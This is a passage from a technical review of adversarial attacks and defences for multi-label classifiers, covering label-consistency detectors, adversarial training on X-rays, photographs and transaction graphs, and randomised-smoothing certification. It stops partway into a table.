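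## Can relations between labels expose an attack?

Label correlation may help an attacker flip many labels at once, but it also lets a defender check whether the predicted labels are consistent. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a motorbike so that the classifier adds the label "cat" but still outputs "vehicle" and leaves out "animal". A program that knows how the three labels relate can detect the contradiction without knowing anything about the attack. Such checks catch many attacks that weren't designed to evade them, but miss most that were.

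### Rules as a training penalty and as a test

Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, start from rules that an expert writes in first-order logic, such as "every cat is an animal". To use a rule in training, they turn it into a number. They treat each label's probability as a degree of truth, multiply for "and", and subtract from one for "not". The rule "if $a$ and $b$, then $c$" fails only when $a$ and $b$ are true and $c$ is false, so its penalty is

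$$p_a\,p_b\,(1-p_c).$$

For the rule "every cat is an animal", the penalty becomes $p_{\text{cat}}(1-p_{\text{animal}})$. With probabilities of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.95 for "animal", the penalty is 0.045. If an attack lowers "animal" to 0.2 and leaves "cat" at 0.9, the penalty rises to 0.72.

Let $\varphi(x)$ be the weighted sum of the penalties for all rules on input $x$. Training minimises the usual loss plus $\lambda$ times the average of $\varphi$ over the training images. Computing $\varphi$ requires no true labels, so unlabelled images can contribute too. After training, the same sum serves as a detector, and the system rejects any input for which

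$$\varphi(x) > \tau .$$

Melacci and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ so that the system rejected about 10% of unaltered validation images.

The detector works only if the labels predicted for attacked inputs break more rules than those predicted for ordinary ones. There is some reason to expect this, because training enforces the rules only on the training images. But if the classifier's predictions follow the rules just as well on nearby inputs that look unlike any training image, the detector can't distinguish attacked inputs from ordinary ones.

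An if-then rule holds whenever its condition is false, so an attack that hides every label satisfies all such rules. Melacci and colleagues therefore add rules requiring that some label apply, and they give the rule about the main labels ten times the usual weight.

### What the rules caught

They tested the method on three image collections. ANIMALS has seven species and 26 more general labels, and its rules include "anything that flies and lays eggs is a bird". CIFAR-100 has 100 classes grouped under 20 parent classes, and PASCAL-Part has 20 kinds of object and 44 parts. Only 30% of the training images had labels.

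The table gives the percentage accuracy on the seven species and the 100 classes. The uninformed attacker worked on a separately trained copy of the classifier and ignored the rules. The informed attacker knew both the classifier and the rules. The $\ell_2$ budgets were 0.5 for ANIMALS and 0.03 for CIFAR-100.

| Classifier | ANIMALS, no attack | Uninformed | Informed | CIFAR-100, no attack | Uninformed | Informed |
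|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98.6 | 51.2 | 25.6 | 59.4 | 48.4 | 29.0 |
| Rules in training | 99.1 | 76.7 | 31.7 | 60.0 | 51.6 | 31.4 |
| Rejection only | 92.7 | 88.9 | 39.3 | 57.4 | 55.1 | 31.1 |
| Both | 93.2 | 98.3 | 60.7 | 56.7 | 60.2 | 37.6 |

On ANIMALS, the full defence nearly cancelled the effect of the uninformed attack and still more than doubled accuracy against the informed one. It helped much less on CIFAR-100, where the rules only link each class to its parent. Successful attacks there often produced a wrong class along with that class's parent, which breaks no rule.

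The scores under attack overstate the benefit. Melacci and colleagues count rejecting an attacked image as correct and rejecting an unaltered image as an error, so a system that rejected every image would get a perfect score under attack. This scoring also explains how the full defence can score higher under attack (98.3%) than without one (93.2%).

The informed attack was probably not the strongest possible either. A standard multiclass attack that did not use the rules but had a better optimiser brought the "rejection only" classifier on ANIMALS down to 36.8%, below the 39.3% in the table. An attacker who combined the better optimiser with knowledge of the rules would presumably lower the score further. Melacci and colleagues acknowledge that an informed attack always escapes detection if the perturbation is large enough.

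These two tests are also less multi-label than they look, because each image has exactly one species or class and the attacks targeted only those labels. In PASCAL-Part, by contrast, one image can show several objects. The detector helped there too, but worked better on classifiers trained without the rules. Small parts such as a beak are hard to recognise, and the resulting false positives interfered with the training penalty.

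Imperfect rules still helped against the uninformed attacker. On ANIMALS, the detector improved accuracy even when Melacci and colleagues removed every rule that mentions mammals or birds, inserted four false rules, or corrupted four true ones. Against the informed attacker, the number of rules made no clear difference.

*Logic Explained Networks* (2021) proposes learning the rules from data instead of writing them by hand, and applies the same detector to photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for the birds' attributes. Learning the rules saves labour, but the learned rules describe the combinations of labels in the training images, which may not include every possible combination.

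### Learning which objects occur together

Other researchers have trained networks to recognise a normal scene instead of using explicit rules. They tested these networks on object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it, not on multi-label classifiers.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) defended Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of an image and then classifies each one. They added a network that passes information between the regions and records how each region's features depend on the other regions and on the whole scene. They then trained an autoencoder for each category on these records. If an attack makes the detector label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the "speed limit" autoencoder receives the record of a sign at a junction and reconstructs it badly, and the large reconstruction error is treated as a sign of an attack.

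They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random attacked region looks more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They tested six kinds of attack on each of two datasets, PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO. Nine of the twelve AUCs were above 0.95, and the lowest was 0.87.

Relations between objects explain only part of this success. When Li and colleagues trained the autoencoders on each region's own features alone, the AUCs were still between 0.81 and 0.98. A table of which objects occur together reached only 0.55 to 0.81 and could not handle attacks that hide or invent an object. The extra context helped most when false alarms had to be rare. With 0.1% of clean regions flagged, the full method caught 54% of altered stop signs, while the version using only each region's own features caught 33%. With 10% flagged, they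 caught 93% and 91%.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% may be high, because it applies to each region and the detector proposes hundreds of regions per image. With 300 regions and independent errors, about a quarter of clean images would contain at least one false alarm. The true share should be lower, since errors in overlapping regions tend to coincide.

The method in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) needs only the object detector's output. It represents each scene as a sentence whose words are objects with rough positions on a three-by-three grid, and trains a language model to fill in missing words. To check an image, it hides each object in turn and records the probability the model assigns to that object, given the others. The lowest probability is the image's score.

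For misclassified and invented objects, the AUCs were between 0.84 and 0.90. For hidden objects, they were 0.74 on VOC and 0.55 on MS-COCO, which is close to chance. Scenes in MS-COCO contain more objects, so the remaining objects still make sense together when one is hidden. The method also missed plausible substitutions, such as a bus relabelled as a car. Yin and colleagues argue that such errors do less harm, since a self-driving car that mistakes a bus for a car will still avoid it.

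### What carries over to multi-label classifiers

A multi-label classifier outputs no boxes, so most of what Li and colleagues measured has no direct counterpart. The language model is easier to transfer because its input could be a plain list of labels. That list would lack positions, however, and Yin and colleagues found that ignoring positions lowered the AUC for all three kinds of attack. It would also lack object counts, since a classifier outputs "person" once whether the picture shows one person or ten.

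Short label lists are a bigger obstacle. VOC images show 1.4 categories on average, so at least 60% show only one. Yin and colleagues left out single-object images because they had no context to check. A classifier would face this problem on most of VOC unless its labels also included parent categories or parts, as in the work by Melacci and colleagues.

It is also unclear whether attacks on a classifier would leave as many contradictions. Li and colleagues confined their digital perturbations to the attacked object, so its surroundings stayed intact. Attacks on classifiers usually alter the whole image. Mahmood and Elhamifar observe that they also often change other labels by accident. These unintended changes could create contradictions, or remove them if related labels flip together.

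### Attackers who keep the scene plausible

The obvious way for an attacker to evade such a check is to change the rest of the output to match the false label. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, give an example in which the attacker made a car register as a television and part of the car park as a table. They tested this kind of attack on the attack detector by Li and colleagues, set to flag 10% of clean images. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks that passed the check and, in brackets, the percentage of all attempts that both fooled the object detector and passed.

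| Dataset and goal | Ordinary attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| VOC, change an object's label | 19.9 (19.3) | 90.5 (80.2) |
| VOC, hide an object | 30.1 (29.7) | 87.2 (86.0) |
| VOC, invent an object | 43.6 (39.5) | 96.4 (65.7) |
| MS-COCO, change an object's label | 11.9 (11.1) | 83.7 (72.7) |
| MS-COCO, hide an object | 11.2 (10.9) | 75.5 (68.6) |
| MS-COCO, invent an object | 19.4 (15.1) | 86.1 (57.1) |

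When the informed attacker changed a label on VOC, the check caught 9.5% of the successful attacks. It also flagged 10% of clean images, so an alarm no longer helped identify an attack. On MS-COCO, the check remained slightly useful, and attacks succeeded less often in scenes with more objects. Having to keep the labels plausible also made it harder for the attacker to fool the object detector, especially when adding an object that wasn't there.

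Melacci and colleagues suggest that attackers will often not know the defender's rules. That may help when the rules are private, but it gives little protection when anyone can learn the patterns from similar photographs. In *ADC*, an attacker trained a substitute for the whole system on different images, and 92.3% of the attacker's successful label changes on VOC still passed the check.

*Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022) studied an attacker who has one attempt and gets no feedback. A simple check flagged any image with two labels that never occur together in the training data. When attackers knew the object detector and had a large budget of 50 on the 0–255 pixel scale, those who ignored the check succeeded on 34.0% of VOC images, and those who planned a plausible set of objects succeeded on 92.6%. Against three detectors they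 had not seen, planning raised success from 25–30% to 51–62% at the same budget, but only from 14–18% to 23–28% at a budget of 10.

These results assume that the attacker and defender have the same statistics about which objects occur together. Cai and colleagues note that this is rarely true in practice, but they did not test what happens when the statistics differ.

### Comparing two models instead of two labels

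A newer form of the idea compares the outputs of two models that perform different tasks on the same image. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, pair an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. Two findings match if they overlap enough and have the same label. With $m$ matches among $n_1$ boxes and $n_2$ outlines, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of $m/n_1$ and $m/n_2$, which simplifies to

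$$C = \frac{2m}{n_1+n_2}.$$

One study attacked 1,000 driving images with PGD and tested 30 pairs of models. Every pair had an AUC above 0.85, and the best reached 0.999. Surprisingly, the best pairs had similar architectures. An attack on one model also caused errors in its partner, but the false objects differed between the two.

This check was much more robust to an informed attacker. For one pair of models, the average score was 0.91 on clean images and at most 0.1 when the attack targeted only one model. An attack designed to fool both models and keep their outputs consistent raised the score to 0.52, but the detector still had an AUC of 0.95.

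But that attack tried to ruin the output for the whole scene. Suppose the two models agree on 20 objects and an attacker hides one of them from the object detector only. The score is then 38/39, or 0.97, above the average for clean images. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues detected a physical patch that made a model miss traffic signs, but their main results do not cover attacks on a single object. Their perturbation budget was also large, at 16/255 or about 0.06, and detection became less reliable as it shrank.

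A multi-label classifier could use the same approach by comparing its labels with those of an object detector, but none of these works tests this.

### False alarms on genuine scenes

A rule such as "every cat is an animal" holds in every photograph, so the labels predicted for an unaltered image can break it only if the classifier makes a mistake. Such mistakes can be common, as they were for the models tested on driving video. Patterns of co-occurrence can also fail in real scenes. Cai and colleagues give a boat beside a stop sign as an example of a suspicious scene, but their check would treat a boat on a trailer at a junction the same way. Real scenes can break some hand-written rules too. In PASCAL-Part, a motorbike must show a wheel, headlight, handlebar or saddle, but a motorbike under a cover may show none of them.

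False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. The check in *ADC* caught about 80% of ordinary label changes on VOC while flagging 10% of clean images. If one image in 1,000 were attacked, the check would raise about eight correct alarms and 999 false ones for every 10,000 images. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

An alarm may also point to the wrong object. Li and colleagues report one case where an attack on a horse made the unaltered rider look suspicious, though they say this was rare. A system that discarded the suspicious object would remove a real person from the scene.

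Consistency checks are most useful when real images rarely break the rules, each image has many related labels, and the attacker does not know the rules and cannot learn them from similar data. A medical archive that sends suspicious scans to a radiologist could tolerate some false alarms. A self-driving car can tolerate fewer, because it must act at once and often depends most on its cameras in unusual scenes. Comparing two models may suit a car better, since both can correctly recognise a boat at a junction even if boats are rare there.

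## Does adversarial training carry over from multiclass models?

Adversarial training generates attacks while a model is learning and trains the model to label the attacked inputs correctly. It carries over to multi-label classifiers, and has made models for chest X-rays, everyday photographs and transaction graphs harder to fool. How much it helps is less certain, because most tests used only a few kinds of attack and some of the training was weaker than the original multiclass version.

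The work is also scattered. In 2022, *MultiGuard* named only one earlier study that had applied adversarial training to multi-label classifiers, although several groups working on chest X-rays had tried it by then.

### One perturbation for many labels

Mądry and colleagues described adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum. With binary cross-entropy, it becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_c \ell_c(x+r)\Big],$$

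where $\ell_c$ is the loss on label $c$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The inner maximum is an attack, usually a few steps of PGD. The outer minimum is an ordinary training step on the attacked input. In multiclass training, the attack only has to lower the probability of one true class. Here a single perturbation has to raise the loss on many labels, and a step that raises it on one label may lower it on another.

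Suppose an input is a single number, and an attacker can change it by any amount $r$ between −1 and 1. Two labels are present, with scores of $2+3r$ and $2-3r$. At $r=0$ the gradients of the two labels' losses cancel, so PGD does not move unless it starts from a random point. At $r=-1$ the first score falls to −1 and its loss rises from 0.13 to 1.31, while the second score rises to 5 and its loss falls to 0.01. Training on this changed input teaches the model to resist attacks on the first label, but almost nothing about resisting attacks on the second.

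Random starts will sometimes lead to $r=1$ instead, so in this example both labels get their turn. If the second score starts at 3, however, the strongest attack always goes for the first label, even though an attacker could still push the second one to its threshold. In general,

$$\max_{r}\ \sum_c \ell_c(x+r)\ \le\ \sum_c\ \max_{r}\ \ell_c(x+r).$$

Adversarial training uses the left side. The right side gives each label its own worst perturbation, which would protect better against an attacker who wants to flip one particular label, but it would need 80 attacks per image on MS-COCO instead of one.

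Absent labels cause a second problem because they far outnumber present ones. An MS-COCO image has about three present labels and 77 absent ones. If the model gives each present label a probability of 0.9 and each absent one 0.02, the present labels contribute a total weight of 0.3 to the attack's gradient and the absent ones 1.54, or 84% of the total. The attack may therefore mostly add false labels during training, leaving the model poorly prepared for attacks that hide true ones. The actual split also depends on how long the labels' gradients are and whether they point the same way. *Class-Level Logit Perturbation* (2022) lists label co-occurrence and the dominance of absent labels as the two main challenges of multi-label classification, even without an attacker.

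### Chest X-rays

One X-ray can show several diseases, but early robustness work did not use multi-label classification. *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh, 2018) merged 14 diseases into a single "disease" class. White-box gradient attacks cut the accuracy of the paper's two networks from about 70% to 1% or less.

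Rao, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, kept the labels separate. They trained a DenseNet-121 on six labels from CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 X-rays, using a mixture of clean images and PGD examples with a budget of 4/255. They report the AUC for separating X-rays with a label from those without it, averaged over the six labels.

Adversarial training barely lowered the AUC on clean images, from 0.878 with ordinary training to 0.876. Under five white-box attacks, the AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.86. An undefended DenseNet scored only 0.03 under PGD, but that attack had a perturbation budget of 0.3, about 19 times the budget used in adversarial training, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much the defence helped.

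The defended model may also be less robust than it appears from these scores. Single-step attacks built on the model itself reduced its AUC to 0.858, while those borrowed from an undefended ResNet-50 reduced it further, to 0.840. Attacks built on the model itself should do more damage than borrowed ones, but even with momentum the two kinds did equal damage. This pattern is a warning sign of gradient masking, a problem in which a defended model produces gradients that can mislead an attack.

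The AUC of the adversarially trained model also dropped sharply as the perturbation budget grew. Rao and colleagues therefore added pixel deflection, which randomly replaces pixels with nearby ones and then removes noise. The combined defence did better than adversarial training alone at budgets above 0.03, but the test was easier because Rao and colleagues built the attacks on it against a different, undefended network. For adversarial training alone, they built the attacks against the defended network itself.

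Rao and colleagues tried three targeted attacks on these models, with poor results. They suggest that the attacks may be too weak, or may not suit multi-label classifiers because they were multiclass methods. The second explanation can't cover all three, since Song and colleagues designed one of them for multi-label models. The paper gives no success rates, so the failure is weak evidence that targeted attacks are hard in this setting.

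Another result suggests that the attacks needed better tuning. PGD became less effective against undefended models once the budget reached 0.3, even though a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so an ideal attack never gets worse as the budget grows.

Later work tried to avoid depending on one perturbation size. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* proposes drawing a new perturbation size between 0.01 and 0.04, and a random number of attack steps from one to five, for each batch of images. About half the batches contain only clean images. This is meant to avoid choosing between a small perturbation size, which gives little robustness, and a large one, which lowers accuracy.

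The drop in performance on clean images varies between datasets. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2020), plain adversarial training significantly lowered the clean AUC in two of three medical experiments, one of them on CT slices of tumours, but not in the third, which used CheXpert. Separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images improved the adversarially trained models in all three, probably because the two kinds of image produce different internal statistics.

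*Learning Interpretable Features via Adversarially Robust Optimization* (2019) uses adversarial training on X-rays to make a classifier rely on the parts of the image that show the disease, rather than for security. Of the models it compares, CheXNet had the highest AUC but was the worst at locating disease, which the paper attributes to a loss that ignores the imbalance between present and absent labels.

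### Attacks that redraw the image

The attack in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (August 2026) tests adversarial training against changes that a pixel budget doesn't describe. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, reconstructs each X-ray, guided by a text prompt. The attack leaves the generator and the classifier unchanged and adjusts only the encoding of the prompt until the reconstructed image makes the classifier miss the diseases that are present.

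To defend the classifier, the researchers added attacked images to the training data and retrained it. The table shows the AUC for the multi-disease task. The undefended scores match those of the EfficientNet classifier, which had an AUC of 0.799 on clean images.

| Defence | Fast gradient sign | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |
| JPEG compression | 0.525 | 0.533 | 0.525 | 0.465 |
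| Retraining, 50% attacked images | 0.568 | 0.577 | 0.575 | 0.494 |
| Retraining, 75% attacked images | 0.581 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.536 |

The strongest retraining recovered about a quarter of the AUC lost to the diffusion attack and about a third of the AUC lost to PGD. With an AUC of 0.536, the classifier was barely better than guessing. JPEG compression hardly helped, although it undid much of the effect of the early attacks by Song and colleagues.

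However, this is not a full test of adversarial training. The min-max objective requires new attacks against the current model at every step, whereas the researchers generated attacked images against the original classifier and added them to the dataset. A retrained model can learn to handle those images and still be vulnerable to new attacks. The results also don't include the retrained classifier's score on clean images, so it is unknown how much performance on them was lost.

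Some of the training labels may also have been wrong. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of attacked images in a single-disease test but for only 73.8% in the multi-disease one. The attack may have changed what the X-ray appears to show in about a quarter of the multi-disease images, and retraining on those images with their original labels could teach the classifier mistakes. This is more likely with multi-label data because every label has to remain true for the label set to stay correct.

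### Training on one label and testing on many

Image-text models offer a way to avoid training on multi-label data. CLIP, the best-known one, scores each label by comparing the image with a short description such as "This is a photo of a dog", so users can apply it to new labels without retraining. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, first posted in December 2025, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) adversarially trained CLIP's image encoder on TinyImageNet, where each picture has one label. They tested the model on MS-COCO without training it on that dataset.

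The usual training loss is poorly suited to this transfer because it applies a softmax. If a training picture shows a person with a dog but has only the label "dog", the loss rewards the model for lowering its score for "person". Lu and colleagues keep this loss but add a second term that pulls the scores on the attacked image towards those on the clean one. Their method, UCAT, turns the cosine similarity $s_k$ between the image and label $k$ into an amount of evidence,

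$$\alpha_k = \exp\!\Big(\frac{s_k+1}{0.07}\Big),$$

and treats these amounts as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The added term measures the divergence between the distributions for the attacked and clean images.

The second term penalises changes in evidence that a comparison of softmax probabilities would miss. For example, if an attack lowers every similarity by 0.07, all the $\alpha_k$ fall by a factor of 2.7, but the softmax output stays the same.

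The table compares UCAT with unmodified CLIP and two earlier methods, TeCoA and FARE. TeCoA uses only the softmax loss on attacked images, and FARE keeps the features of attacked images close to CLIP's original features. UCAT, TeCoA and FARE all used a training budget of 1/255. The scores are the F1 for the top three labels on MS-COCO, in percent, with mAP in brackets. The attack is a 100-step version of Carlini and Wagner's method.

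| Model | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 45.9 (52.0) | 25.5 (17.7) | 10.2 (6.7) | 3.9 (3.8) |
| TeCoA | 34.1 (46.3) | 30.6 (37.3) | 25.2 (27.9) | 19.9 (17.6) |
| FARE | 44.4 (49.2) | 33.9 (29.2) | 22.7 (16.2) | 13.4 (8.1) |
| UCAT | 42.1 (47.1) | 37.0 (37.6) | 31.8 (29.3) | 21.6 (14.6) |

Robustness learned from single-label images transfers to multi-label classification. At a budget of 2/255, twice the training budget, UCAT's F1 was three times that of unmodified CLIP. TeCoA's F1 on clean images fell by 12 points, which fits the concern about the softmax loss, while UCAT's fell by only four. UCAT's advantage is mainly at the top of the label ranking. At 4/255, TeCoA had a higher mAP than UCAT, and Lu and colleagues note that their gains are smaller on mAP because it covers the order of all labels, including unlikely ones.

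The MS-COCO test uses only one attack, and a model's accuracy can be much lower under a different one. Lu and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks, on 16 single-label datasets. After lighter training, FARE's average accuracy was 12.6% under Carlini and Wagner's method but 2.3% under AutoAttack. UCAT's barely changed, from 31.4% to 30.6%. UCAT may well hold up under AutoAttack on MS-COCO too, but Lu and colleagues don't report that result. They also did not train a version on multi-label images, so the experiment can't show whether that would work better.

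### Transaction graphs

The clearest case of adversarial training on multi-label data comes from October 2026 and involves no images. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* studies networks of accounts linked by payments. In its synthetic test, each of 8,192 accounts has 11 yes-or-no labels for patterns associated with money laundering, such as lying on a cycle of five payments. The attacker redirects a limited share of the payments to other accounts. (The paper's more realistic money-laundering task is binary.)

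Payments are discrete, so the attack gives each payment a probability of being redirected and each possible recipient a share of that probability. It adjusts the probabilities and shares by gradient descent while keeping the expected number of redirected payments within the budget. It then draws 25 graphs from these probabilities and keeps the most damaging one.

The attack lowers the average of $\sigma(m)$, the multi-label loss discussed earlier, where $m$ is positive when the model gets a label right. This concentrates the attack on labels near the decision boundary. The next table compares the absolute slopes of this loss and cross-entropy.

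| Score $m$ | Sigmoid loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (confidently right) | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 0 (decision boundary) | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| −4 (confidently wrong) | 0.018 | 0.982 |

Cross-entropy and the sigmoid loss treat confidently correct labels alike but differ on labels that have already flipped. If one label has flipped and sits at −4 while another is at 0, cross-entropy gives two thirds of the weight to the first, where the attacker has nothing left to gain, and the sigmoid loss gives it only 7%. This is a good argument for the sigmoid loss, but the multi-label experiments compare the attack only with random redirection, so they do not measure how much the loss itself contributes.

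The researchers trained models adversarially by running the attack at every training step. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the 11 labels. With 10% of payments redirected, the undefended model's score fell from 99% to 80%, while the adversarially trained models scored about 88%. On the unaltered graph, the adversarially trained models stayed near 99%. Redirecting 0.5% of payments during training gave most of the benefit. The results varied little across nine runs with different random seeds.

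Averages hide large differences between labels. Under attack, an undefended model's detection of five- and six-payment cycles fell from near perfect to below 60%. Detection hardly changed for two labels, which count an account's outgoing payments and the different accounts it pays, because the attack alters only who receives a payment. Including these two labels in the average makes the model look more robust.

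This test also lacks one of the main difficulties of multi-label training, rare labels. Each pattern applies to between 19% and 77% of accounts, whereas the average MS-COCO label applies to fewer than 4% of images. Redirecting a payment can also break a real cycle. The attack's objective still uses the original graph's labels, so a model that correctly stops reporting the cycle may count as wrong, as with the X-rays whose appearance changed.

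### Rare labels

Long label lists make the imbalance far worse. Qaraei and Babbar (2021), in *Adversarial Examples for Extreme Multilabel Text Classification*, attacked two classifiers trained on AmazonCat-13K and Wikipedia-31K. AmazonCat-13K has 13,330 labels, of which about five apply to each document. Wikipedia-31K has 30,938 labels, of which about 19 apply to each document, and its average label has fewer than nine training examples.

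Their black-box attack masks each word in turn to find the ones that affect the target label most. It then replaces them with words from the language model BERT, changing up to 10% of the text. In one example, replacing "executives" with "companies" in a text about a form of shorthand moved the label "shorthand" from fifth place to seventh, out of the top five.

Removing a correct label succeeded in 84% to 97% of cases, and on average the attacks changed no more than 2.2% of the words. Adding a false label was much harder, with success rates of 2% to 49% on randomly chosen documents and 12% to 54% on documents that already had a label related to the false one. The altered texts were also much less similar to the originals. Qaraei and Babbar explain that it is easier to find and replace the words that support a label than to search an entire vocabulary for new words that would suggest another.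 They call the classifiers robust to added labels, but success rates of around 50% are too high for that description.

Rare labels were the easiest to remove. Qaraei and Babbar attacked only labels that the classifier had predicted correctly. When they counted only attacks that kept the text very similar, the success rate was over 30 points higher for the rarest labels than for the most common ones, for both classifiers on both datasets. One likely reason is that rare labels barely make the list of predicted labels. In the paper's printed examples, they started in fourth or fifth place, so a small drop in score was enough to remove them.

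They then retrained the classifiers with losses that give more weight to present labels, especially rare ones:

$$\sum_j \big(C_j W_j\, \ell_j^{+} + \ell_j^{-}\big), \qquad C_j = \frac{1-0.9}{1-0.9^{\,n_j}} .$$

Here $\ell_j^{+}$ is the loss when label $j$ is present, $\ell_j^{-}$ is the loss when it is absent, and $n_j$ is the number of training examples with that label. $C_j$ is 1 for a label with one example, 0.15 for a label with ten, and close to 0.1 for common labels. $W_j$ adds weight to labels that annotators often leave out. Some of the retrained models used only $W_j$.

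These losses cut the success rate of attacks on the rarest labels by 10 to 40 points, although they were not designed to resist attacks. Weighting present labels more heavily should raise the scores of rare labels and so move them further from the cut-off. On Wikipedia-31K, common labels became easier to attack, mostly because of "wiki" and "wikipedia", which apply to more than 80% of documents and receive tiny weights. Qaraei and Babbar tested the new losses only against attacks that remove labels, and higher scores for rare labels could make those labels easier to add falsely.

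Qaraei and Babbar did not try adversarial training because it requires so much computation. Each attack runs BERT several times, and AmazonCat-13K has 1.19 million training documents. Adversarial training might not have helped rare labels much anyway, since they cite two multiclass image studies in which it widened the accuracy gap between common and rare classes.

For linear classifiers, there is a much cheaper option. Babbar and Schölkopf (2018), in *Adversarial Extreme Multi-label Classification*, treat the difference between training and test documents as if an adversary had caused it, because documents with the same rare label often share few words. For a classifier with weights $w$, an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size ε can lower the score by at most

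$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1 = \varepsilon \sum_d |w_d| .$$

Training against the worst perturbation is then equivalent to penalizing the absolute values of the weights, so it requires no generated attacks. Babbar and Schölkopf train a separate classifier for each label, so each label has its own worst perturbation instead of sharing one. The method improved accuracy on rare labels, as intended, but they did not test it against deliberate attacks.

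### Multiclass tools that remain untested

Plain PGD training is the only standard multiclass training method that has been tested directly on several kinds of multi-label data. *The Demon is in Ambiguity* also tests it on incomplete labels. Yang, Han and Zhang proposed a penalty on attackability that does not require generating attacks.

TRADES, a common multiclass alternative, seems to have no published multi-label test. It trains on the clean image's true label and adds a penalty when the prediction changes under attack:

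$$\ell(x,y) + \beta \max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+r)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The multiclass formula, $\sum_c p_c \log(p_c/p'_c)$, where $p'_c$ is the probability under attack, assumes that the probabilities sum to one. Sigmoid outputs do not, and the formula can then give the wrong signal. If a label's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, its term is −0.29, so training would reward the change. A multi-label version needs a second term for the label's absence:

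$$\sum_c \Big[p_c \log\frac{p_c}{p'_c} + (1-p_c)\log\frac{1-p_c}{1-p'_c}\Big].$$

The same change then incurs a penalty of 0.51. The closest existing method is the second defence in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, which adds a KL penalty and weights it more heavily on images the model misclassifies. Its formula uses the probability of a single true class, so it also needs adapting for images that show several diseases.

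A multi-label version of TRADES would need careful testing. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that gradient masking can make even multiclass models trained with TRADES appear more robust than they are. The paper advises against fully trusting unmodified TRADES as a baseline.

Researchers have tried extra training data only in limited ways. The diffusion paper describes SADA, which combines single-step adversarial training with synthetic X-rays from Stable Diffusion and reportedly improves robustness. CLIP also benefits from its very large original training set. But no multi-label experiment seems to have kept the adversarial training fixed and varied only the amount of extra data.

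The most important gap is the lack of a strong attack ensemble, since without one the gains from any defence are hard to trust. AutoAttack combines several attacks, including one that uses no gradients, but it assumes a single true class. One of its losses compares that class's score with the highest score among the other classes, which makes little sense for a photograph with three true labels. Mahmood and Elhamifar used one of its components, AutoPGD, but only against undefended models. A multi-label ensemble would also need separate attacks for removing and adding labels. In Qaraei and Babbar's tests, the success rates for these two goals differed by at least 30 points on every model and dataset, so a defence tested against only one of them could look far stronger than it is.

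## What robustness can be proved?

A classifier that survives every known attack may still fall to a stronger one. Certified defences rule out this risk for attacks within a stated budget. Two have been made for multi-label classifiers. *MultiGuard* covers changes to the whole image up to a certain $\ell_2$ size, and *PatchDEMUX* covers changes of any size inside a small patch. Searches up to December 2026 found no later certified defence for these classifiers.

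### Voting over noisy copies

MultiGuard builds on randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds different Gaussian noise to each, classifies them and returns the most common answer. The method works with any classifier. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so the noisy copies of the attacked image look much like those of the original, which limits how much the distribution of answers can change.

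Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $R$ the $\ell_2$ size of the attacker's change. Suppose a class wins a share $p$ of the votes on the original image. In the worst case, the classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the change, and the attack pushes the copies straight towards it. The class then keeps a share of

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - R/s\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. No classifier that starts with the same share can lose more. With $s = 0.5$ and $R = 0.5$, a share of 90% can fall to 61% at worst. A class with more than half the votes always wins, so the prediction cannot change as long as $R < s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which is 0.64 in this example.

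Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network. The defender estimates a lower bound on $p$ from a sample of noisy copies of the input, so the guarantee holds only with high confidence, usually 99.9%.

The noise also makes images harder to classify. The table shows the percentage of images from ImageNet, a multiclass dataset with 1,000 classes, that Cohen and colleagues' models provably classify correctly at each radius. The figures come from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019).

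| Noise $s$ | No attack | $R = 0.5$ | $R = 1.0$ | $R = 1.5$ | $R = 2.0$ |
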